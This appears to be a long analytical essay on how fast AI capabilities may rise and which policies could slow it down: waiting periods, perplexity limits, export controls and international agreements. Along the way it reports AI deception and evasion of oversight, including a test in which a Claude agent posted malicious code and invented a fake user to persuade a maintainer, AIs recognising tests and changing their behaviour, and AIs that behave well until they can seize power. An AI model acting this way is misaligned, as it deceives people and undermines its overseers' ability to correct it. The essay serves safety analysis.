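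*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. But if AI took a third of all jobs, the people who lost them could still vote, and the state would still need most other workers. They might stop the process through elections or strikes long before AI could run an army. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that AI surveillance and automated security forces could make protest ineffective. The outcome then depends largely on whether AI takes over surveillance and security before or after people start to resist.

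Shulman's doubt about half-failed states applies here too. People with obedient AI could ask it to warn them if they were losing influence and to help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues think that knowing about the problem might not be enough, because any company or country that held back alone would lose to its competitors. Their comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive, because Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil. It seems very likely that people would lose bargaining power if AI could do nearly every job, but much less certain that the loss would be worldwide and permanent.

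### Steering many systems at once

When many developers advance together, no single AI dominates, but people still have to control the AIs as a group. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI employees. Even if no single employee were especially powerful, people could not later take the work back, because the employees together would be far more powerful than humans and almost none of them would want the change.

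*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, so tests of individual models might not reveal it. Much of the prevention would therefore come after release, in managing how AI enters the economy and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

A slow, widely shared rise could still produce a single dominant system, because separate AIs might merge. The AI writer Wei Dai suggested in the comments on Christiano's post that AI-run companies could merge more easily than human ones, because AIs could adopt common goals or become copies of one another. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others might allow them to gain an advantage. One AI could end up running a whole economy and then become powerful enough to overcome the rest of the world.

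Divisions between people would also help an AI that was resisting control. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that such an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. He also described a small-scale case from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, then invented another user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

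Having many AIs also helps, because some can restrain the others. Suppose there are ten AIs and each has a 5% chance of secretly seeking influence. If the chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one AI is an influence-seeker, but only about one chance in ten trillion that all ten are. If the ten are copies of one model, there is a 5% chance that all of them are influence-seekers, and otherwise none is. Ten independent AIs are therefore safer than ten copies if the good ones can contain a bad one, but more dangerous if a single bad one can do irreparable harm. In practice, different AIs would share some faults, because developers use similar methods and much of the same training data.

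### Yudkowsky and Soares on a slow rise

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, similarly argues that AI can go far beyond human ability, that superintelligent AI will pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that such an AI would be lethal. None of these premises specifies how long the rise takes.

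The main reason a slow rise would not save people, on this view, is that they can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to take over, and must then rely on those methods with AI that is strong enough. However gradually AI improves, at some point one AI or a group of them becomes able to take over for the first time, and if the methods fail then, nobody gets another try. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that developers train modern AI without understanding what it has learned. More time helps with this only if developers come to understand it.

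An AI's incentives can change suddenly even if its abilities don't. In a gradual rise, the last AI that couldn't take over would be almost as capable as the first that could, so methods that worked on one would probably work on the other, but they might not if the incentives had changed. Christiano's influence-seekers behave well until society can no longer recover from their failure, so on this point his account agrees with Yudkowsky's. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. This makes tests less reliable, though it is a long way from waiting for a chance to seize power.

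In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier complains that the book contains "premises that aren't fully explained". One that needs a lot of explanation is that lessons from weaker AI will fail at the crucial moment. There is good reason to fear that they might, but the book's title expresses near certainty.

### What people could do with more time

A slow rise would change who works on AI safety. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, points out that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. People already worried about catastrophe would therefore do most of the research on making AI do what people intend. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI shows many of the same problems first, and companies work on them for commercial reasons. Those most worried about catastrophe should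 then look for the problems that companies will neglect. For example, a company will quickly fix an AI that gives customers the wrong refunds, but it has less reason to check whether an AI that behaves perfectly now would misbehave if it had more power.

Several years with roughly human-level AI would also give safety researchers real examples to study and a great deal of extra labour. The help would be uneven, because current models do best at work a computer can check, and deciding whether a safety plan is sound takes judgement. People would also have to trust the AI doing this work. In 2019 Christiano thought that weaker AI could catch a stronger one faking evidence of its success, since most ways of faking it involve suspicious intermediate steps. He expected this to stop working eventually, but quite late. Yudkowsky's critics understand him to expect failure even after ten years of such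 help.

Institutions could adapt as well. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that, on balance, the world would be better prepared for an intelligence explosion if AI had already spread through the economy. For example, governments might use it to make better decisions. More people could use AI to develop biological weapons, but others could use it to strengthen defences against them.

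Useful warnings may still be rare. Christiano noted in *What failure looks like* that if people deal promptly with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before a disaster. As they get better at fixing visible faults, they may also see less reason to prepare for hidden ones.

### Which dangers time reduces

| Danger | Effect of a slower rise |
|---|---|
| Faults that weaker AIs also have | Reduces it, because developers can find and fix them safely |
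| Poor security and unprepared governments | Reduces it if people do the work in time |
| Sudden mass unemployment | Reduces it, because people can retrain and governments can arrange support |
| Loss of bargaining power once AI can do nearly every job | Mostly postpones it, unless people find another source of influence |
| AI that behaves well until it can win | Postpones it, unless researchers learn to detect it |
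| Dependence on AI that nobody can switch off | May increase it, as people hand over more work |
| Dangerous abilities in many people's hands | Could go either way, since defences also have time to improve |

Each additional year of a slower rise may bring some risk of war, misuse or a serious accident. Suppose the risk of catastrophe when AI first becomes able to take over is 30% after a two-year rise, but only 10% after a 20-year rise, because people have prepared. Whether the slower rise is safer overall then depends on how dangerous each year of the rise is.

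| Additional risk per year | Total risk in a 2-year rise | Total risk in a 20-year rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| 1% | 31% | 26% |
| 2% | 33% | 40% |

Nobody knows the real figures, and the early years of a long rise would probably be safer than the later ones. But in this example, a yearly risk of 2% is enough to make the slow rise more dangerous overall, even though preparation removes two thirds of the risk at the crucial moment.

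A slow loss of control can also become irreversible before people notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course but thinks it still makes sense to speak of a point of no return. That point could come years before anything looks like a takeover, for instance when the last people able to run a power grid without AI retire.

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

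Christiano has long argued that AI would rise smoothly. Yet according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happened on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen opposing the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

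In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen. In an earlier interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (AI Impacts), he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse on average, and called the number made up. That figure measured lost value over the whole future, so it isn't directly comparable with the chance of a takeover in a single year, but he has clearly become much more alarmed.

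*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's findings at Anthropic both influenced the board member. In *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026), he argues that machine learning research resembles mathematics and could see a similar surge. He says it is messier and needs more computing power, but AI companies are putting far more effort into automating it. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

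These warnings are consistent with Christiano's earlier view, since his definition of a slow takeoff allowed for very fast change. He did tell Patel there was "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth", as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In context, he seems to have meant that people would have to slow the process and that much would go wrong, so the remark is weak evidence about whether AI's abilities would jump.

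His 2026 figures are weak evidence about a rise lasting decades, because his main fear for the next year is that automated research will make AI improve very quickly. The case for danger in a slow rise rests on his 2019 argument. His recent warnings are relevant to whether people could get more time if they wanted it. He thinks security at AI companies is so poor that if one of them delayed a powerful model for safety reasons, somebody might steal it and carry on. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they have fixed their security. According to Patel, he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

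Forecasters who expect a slower rise can still want preparations to begin now. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%, but they agreed that society needed a workable plan in either case.

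## Which policies act on speed, height, jumps and concentration

A government or company can try to change how fast AI capability rises, how high it goes, how large each step is, or how far one developer gets ahead. Most current proposals would directly change only one of these. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two AI companies published plans with different targets. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), mainly proposes limiting how fast AI improves itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposes limiting how far AI gets ahead of people.

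| Proposal | Changes directly | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| One developer delays a training run | Speed, slightly | Narrows the lead if that developer is ahead |
| Developers wait before using new models for AI research | Speed | A lag of a few months becomes a smaller gap in ability |
| A cap on computing power for AI research | Speed | Favours whoever uses chips most efficiently |
| Limits on how capable AI may become | Height | Followers catch up at the limit |
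| Training and releasing models in stages | Jumps | Slows progress a little |
| An international agreement | Speed or height, for everyone who joins | Makes secret projects more valuable |
| One joint project | Concentration | Removes the pressure to race |
| Export controls on chips | Concentration, between countries | Slows the countries that can't buy them |
| Protection against theft and copying | Concentration | Makes it safer for the leader to slow down |

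### Why a six-week delay gains only a few days

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the delay lasts from November to January and mainly gives Anthropic time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

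The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, and the delayed model will benefit from whatever they find. The company loses mainly the extra help that the new model would have given in the meantime. If that model would have made research 6% faster, Anthropic loses about two and a half days of research over the 42 days.

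The delay could still be worthwhile, since six weeks of security work makes a model harder to steal whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive later. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow progress for longer than the delay does.

### Waiting before using a new model

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He hopes to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

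A repeated wait has more effect than a single delay because it slows every round of self-improvement. Suppose each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed to make, and doubles the speed of research once its developer can use it. During a 60-day wait, the developer keeps working with the best model it is already allowed to use.

| Model | Day finished without a wait | Day finished with a 60-day wait | Delay in days |
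|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 180 | 210 | 30 |
| 3 | 210 | 270 | 60 |
| 4 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 5 | 232.5 | 330 | 97.5 |

The delay grows longer than a single wait because each late model delays the ones after it, but it is much shorter than the 240 days that four complete stops would add. Without the wait, models arrive at shorter and shorter intervals and the curve becomes vertical at day 240. The wait prevents this by setting a minimum generation time, though progress still accelerates.

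Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a similar pattern in the AI Futures Project's more detailed model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimates agree partly because both come from the same group's modelling.

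They may also be too high. Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. But Amodei would let an agency extend the period substantially.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop, but Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

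### Other ways to control the pace

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that developers may use for AI research. How much this would slow progress depends on whether the chips run only experiments or also the AI that does the research labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, cutting the computing power for experiments to a quarter halves the pace at which algorithms improve. If AI also does all the labour and its chips are cut to a quarter too, the pace falls to a quarter.

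A rule could instead take effect only when progress speeds up. Anthropic's safety policy sets one threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which would put the company at the threshold. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI alone, which would not. Whether the company has reached the threshold therefore depends on whether other causes of acceleration count.

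A pace threshold can also trigger too late, because measuring a change in pace takes months of test scores. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A threshold set at double the old pace would detect some of that acceleration, but it wouldn't limit how capable AI becomes, because AI that kept improving at 1.9 times the old pace would never cross it.

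Regulators could also ask developers to report their generation times (how long each round of improvement takes), which Ord considers a neglected but pivotal influence on any intelligence explosion. These reports could give earlier warning than test scores. If one company's rounds shrink from six months to three and then to six weeks, it may soon progress much faster than a company whose rounds still take six months, even if their models have improved equally so far. A company could report the length of a round without describing its methods, which matters because Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence to protect such information. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as a round, since some feedback loops take seconds and others take months.

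### Limiting how capable AI becomes

Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

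A height limit requires a scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggests perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the next four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the same as if each word had a probability of 1/4. The model's perplexity is 4, because it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

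Better prediction also means better compression. A computer could store this text in two bits a word using the first model, or one bit a word using the second. Pachocki thinks training better compressors is the main source of AI's general ability, and that other methods mostly put this ability to use.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, as usual, both values correspond to a perplexity of about 2. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a better method than reading a model's written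 reasoning.

Developers can't yet compare their figures directly. Models read text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If one model gives a word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity for that word is 4. Another model might split the same word in two and give each part a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, although it is no better at predicting the whole word. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to a shared limit than they were, as Davidmanheim points out. Measuring uncertainty per character of text would fix this problem if every company used the same text.

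#### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss measures only the result of pretraining, not of the reinforcement learning that follows.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples, which compare OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

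Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third objection is that companies that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has said that flawed training environments had already contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) includes another point from Kaplan's reply, that developers could use their time at the limit to find better training methods and so might advance quickly once it loosened.

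OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they came nearly three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity could have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Training compute is not an adequate substitute for these measurements. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule covering only training runs above that size would have missed them.

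None of these measures shows directly how far AI is ahead of people. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, as Yudkowsky remarked in response to OpenAI's figures. Regulators would have to set a limit before knowing what AI could do at that level, or set it too late, after a dangerous ability had appeared.

### Making each step smaller

A developer can reduce jumps by training a model in stages, pausing to test it after each stage, and gradually giving more users access. If capability rises a thousandfold over ten releases, each release is about twice as capable as the last. People can then find faults in one model before a much more powerful one arrives.

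Ord's list of possible restrictions includes a maximum increase in capability per month and compulsory pauses at set levels. A monthly maximum limits both speed and jumps, while a pause gives people time to examine a model without limiting how fast AI reaches that level. Both depend on tests that detect the abilities that matter. Doubling the computing power used for training is a small step by one measure, but it might suddenly improve an ability nobody is measuring, such as finding security flaws.

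Staged release affects only what the public sees. If a company used three new models internally, each twice as capable as the last, and released only the third, the public would see an eightfold jump. Amodei would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also wants embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could see the intermediate models. They would be most useful if they could report a dangerous model before the company moved on to the next.

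Keeping a dangerous model private may well be the right decision, since release could help attackers. But withholding it can increase the public jump in capability, and can also increase the company's lead if the company uses the model for its own research. Slowing internal use would reduce that lead more than slowing release would.

### Keeping developers level or apart

Export controls on chips widen the lead of countries that have the best chips. Anthropic's plan includes holding to American controls while seeking to cooperate with China on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls. Such controls don't slow the leader, so they limit how many countries can build powerful AI but not how powerful it becomes.

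Protection against theft and distillation also preserves a lead. It supports limits on speed and height too, since a thief could otherwise ignore them.

An international agreement could keep the main developers closer together by slowing all of them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to slow everybody do not exist yet. One signatory warns that bad implementation could make things worse.

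Plans for international action differ greatly in how much time they are meant to gain. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland writes that the group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

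### When the aims conflict

If nobody else slows down, the leader can delay the arrival of a given capability by no more than its own lead. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival and stops for a year. The rival reaches the leader's level after three months and keeps going, so the world gains at most three months and the more cautious company loses its influence over what happens next. If followers depend on the leader's discoveries, they will take longer to catch up, but they may still overtake it.

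The main difficulty with relying on voluntary delays is that the leading companies' lead may be shorter than the time needed to make superintelligence safe. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That might be enough if making superintelligence safe takes only a little more work. Lifland thinks it will take many years, so he considers an international agreement necessary.

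If Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, the company also loses little of its research lead, though its next model may still come out weeks later than planned. A leader acting alone would lose much more of its lead by adopting a measure strong enough to slow the whole rise in capabilities.

A joint project would solve the racing problem by having the leading developers work together. It could stop for a year to test an AI without worrying that a rival might overtake it. But whoever controlled the project would have the best AI, the most chips and perhaps no serious rival. OpenAI argues that competition helps prevent such a concentration of power. The people in charge might be particularly hard to remove if AI had already replaced many of the workers and soldiers whose cooperation governments normally need.

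Several projects could instead agree to follow the same limits. No single owner would control all the AI, but each project would have a reason to cheat, and the reward for cheating would grow as research got faster. If AI research ran at ten times its old pace, one month of secret work would produce as much progress as ten months did before. An agreement to limit speed therefore makes an agreement on concentration easier to keep.

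A height limit also needs some control of speed. Suppose regulators allow AI to become 1,000 times as capable as it is today and test the best model every month. If capability doubles every three months, it takes about two and a half years to reach the limit, and the regulators get around 30 tests. If it doubles every three days, AI can go from today's level to above the limit between one monthly test and the next.

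OpenAI's figures show that the time before models reach a policy limit can shrink quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at about 0.156 a year. Models would now reach a limit set 0.05 below the log-perplexity of today's best model in less than four months, rather than the more than two years it would have taken at the old rate. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the change may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. If the acceleration is real, a limit that seemed years away in 2025 could need enforcing within months.

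Export controls can also conflict with international agreements. Controls help the United States keep its lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down. But the controls may also convince China that the United States wants time to win the race rather than to make AI safe. Chinese leaders would then have less reason to accept a common limit, although the United States might be able to offer them more chips in return.

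### Planning for slow progress and weak AI

A government can be right about how fast AI will improve and still prepare for the wrong problem. Suppose a government correctly expects AI capability to double every year, starting from 1 today, and gives itself 15 years to adapt. It also assumes that AI will level off at about 10, where human experts can still check the AI's work. So the government hires inspectors and pays for job retraining, but spends nothing on ways to supervise AI whose plans people can't follow.

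AI passes 10 after about three years and four months, and from then on the inspectors can't tell whether its work is sound. After ten years AI has reached about 1,000, while the government has five years of its plan left and nobody working on its current problem. Completing the plan sooner would only have produced more inspectors who couldn't judge the AI's work.

A successful slowdown could make this mistake more likely. If a law held AI at 10 for several years, people might conclude that AI could go no further. They might then cut research on supervising stronger systems and eventually repeal the law because it seemed unnecessary. Capability would start doubling again, and the only safeguards would be ones designed for AI that people could still understand.
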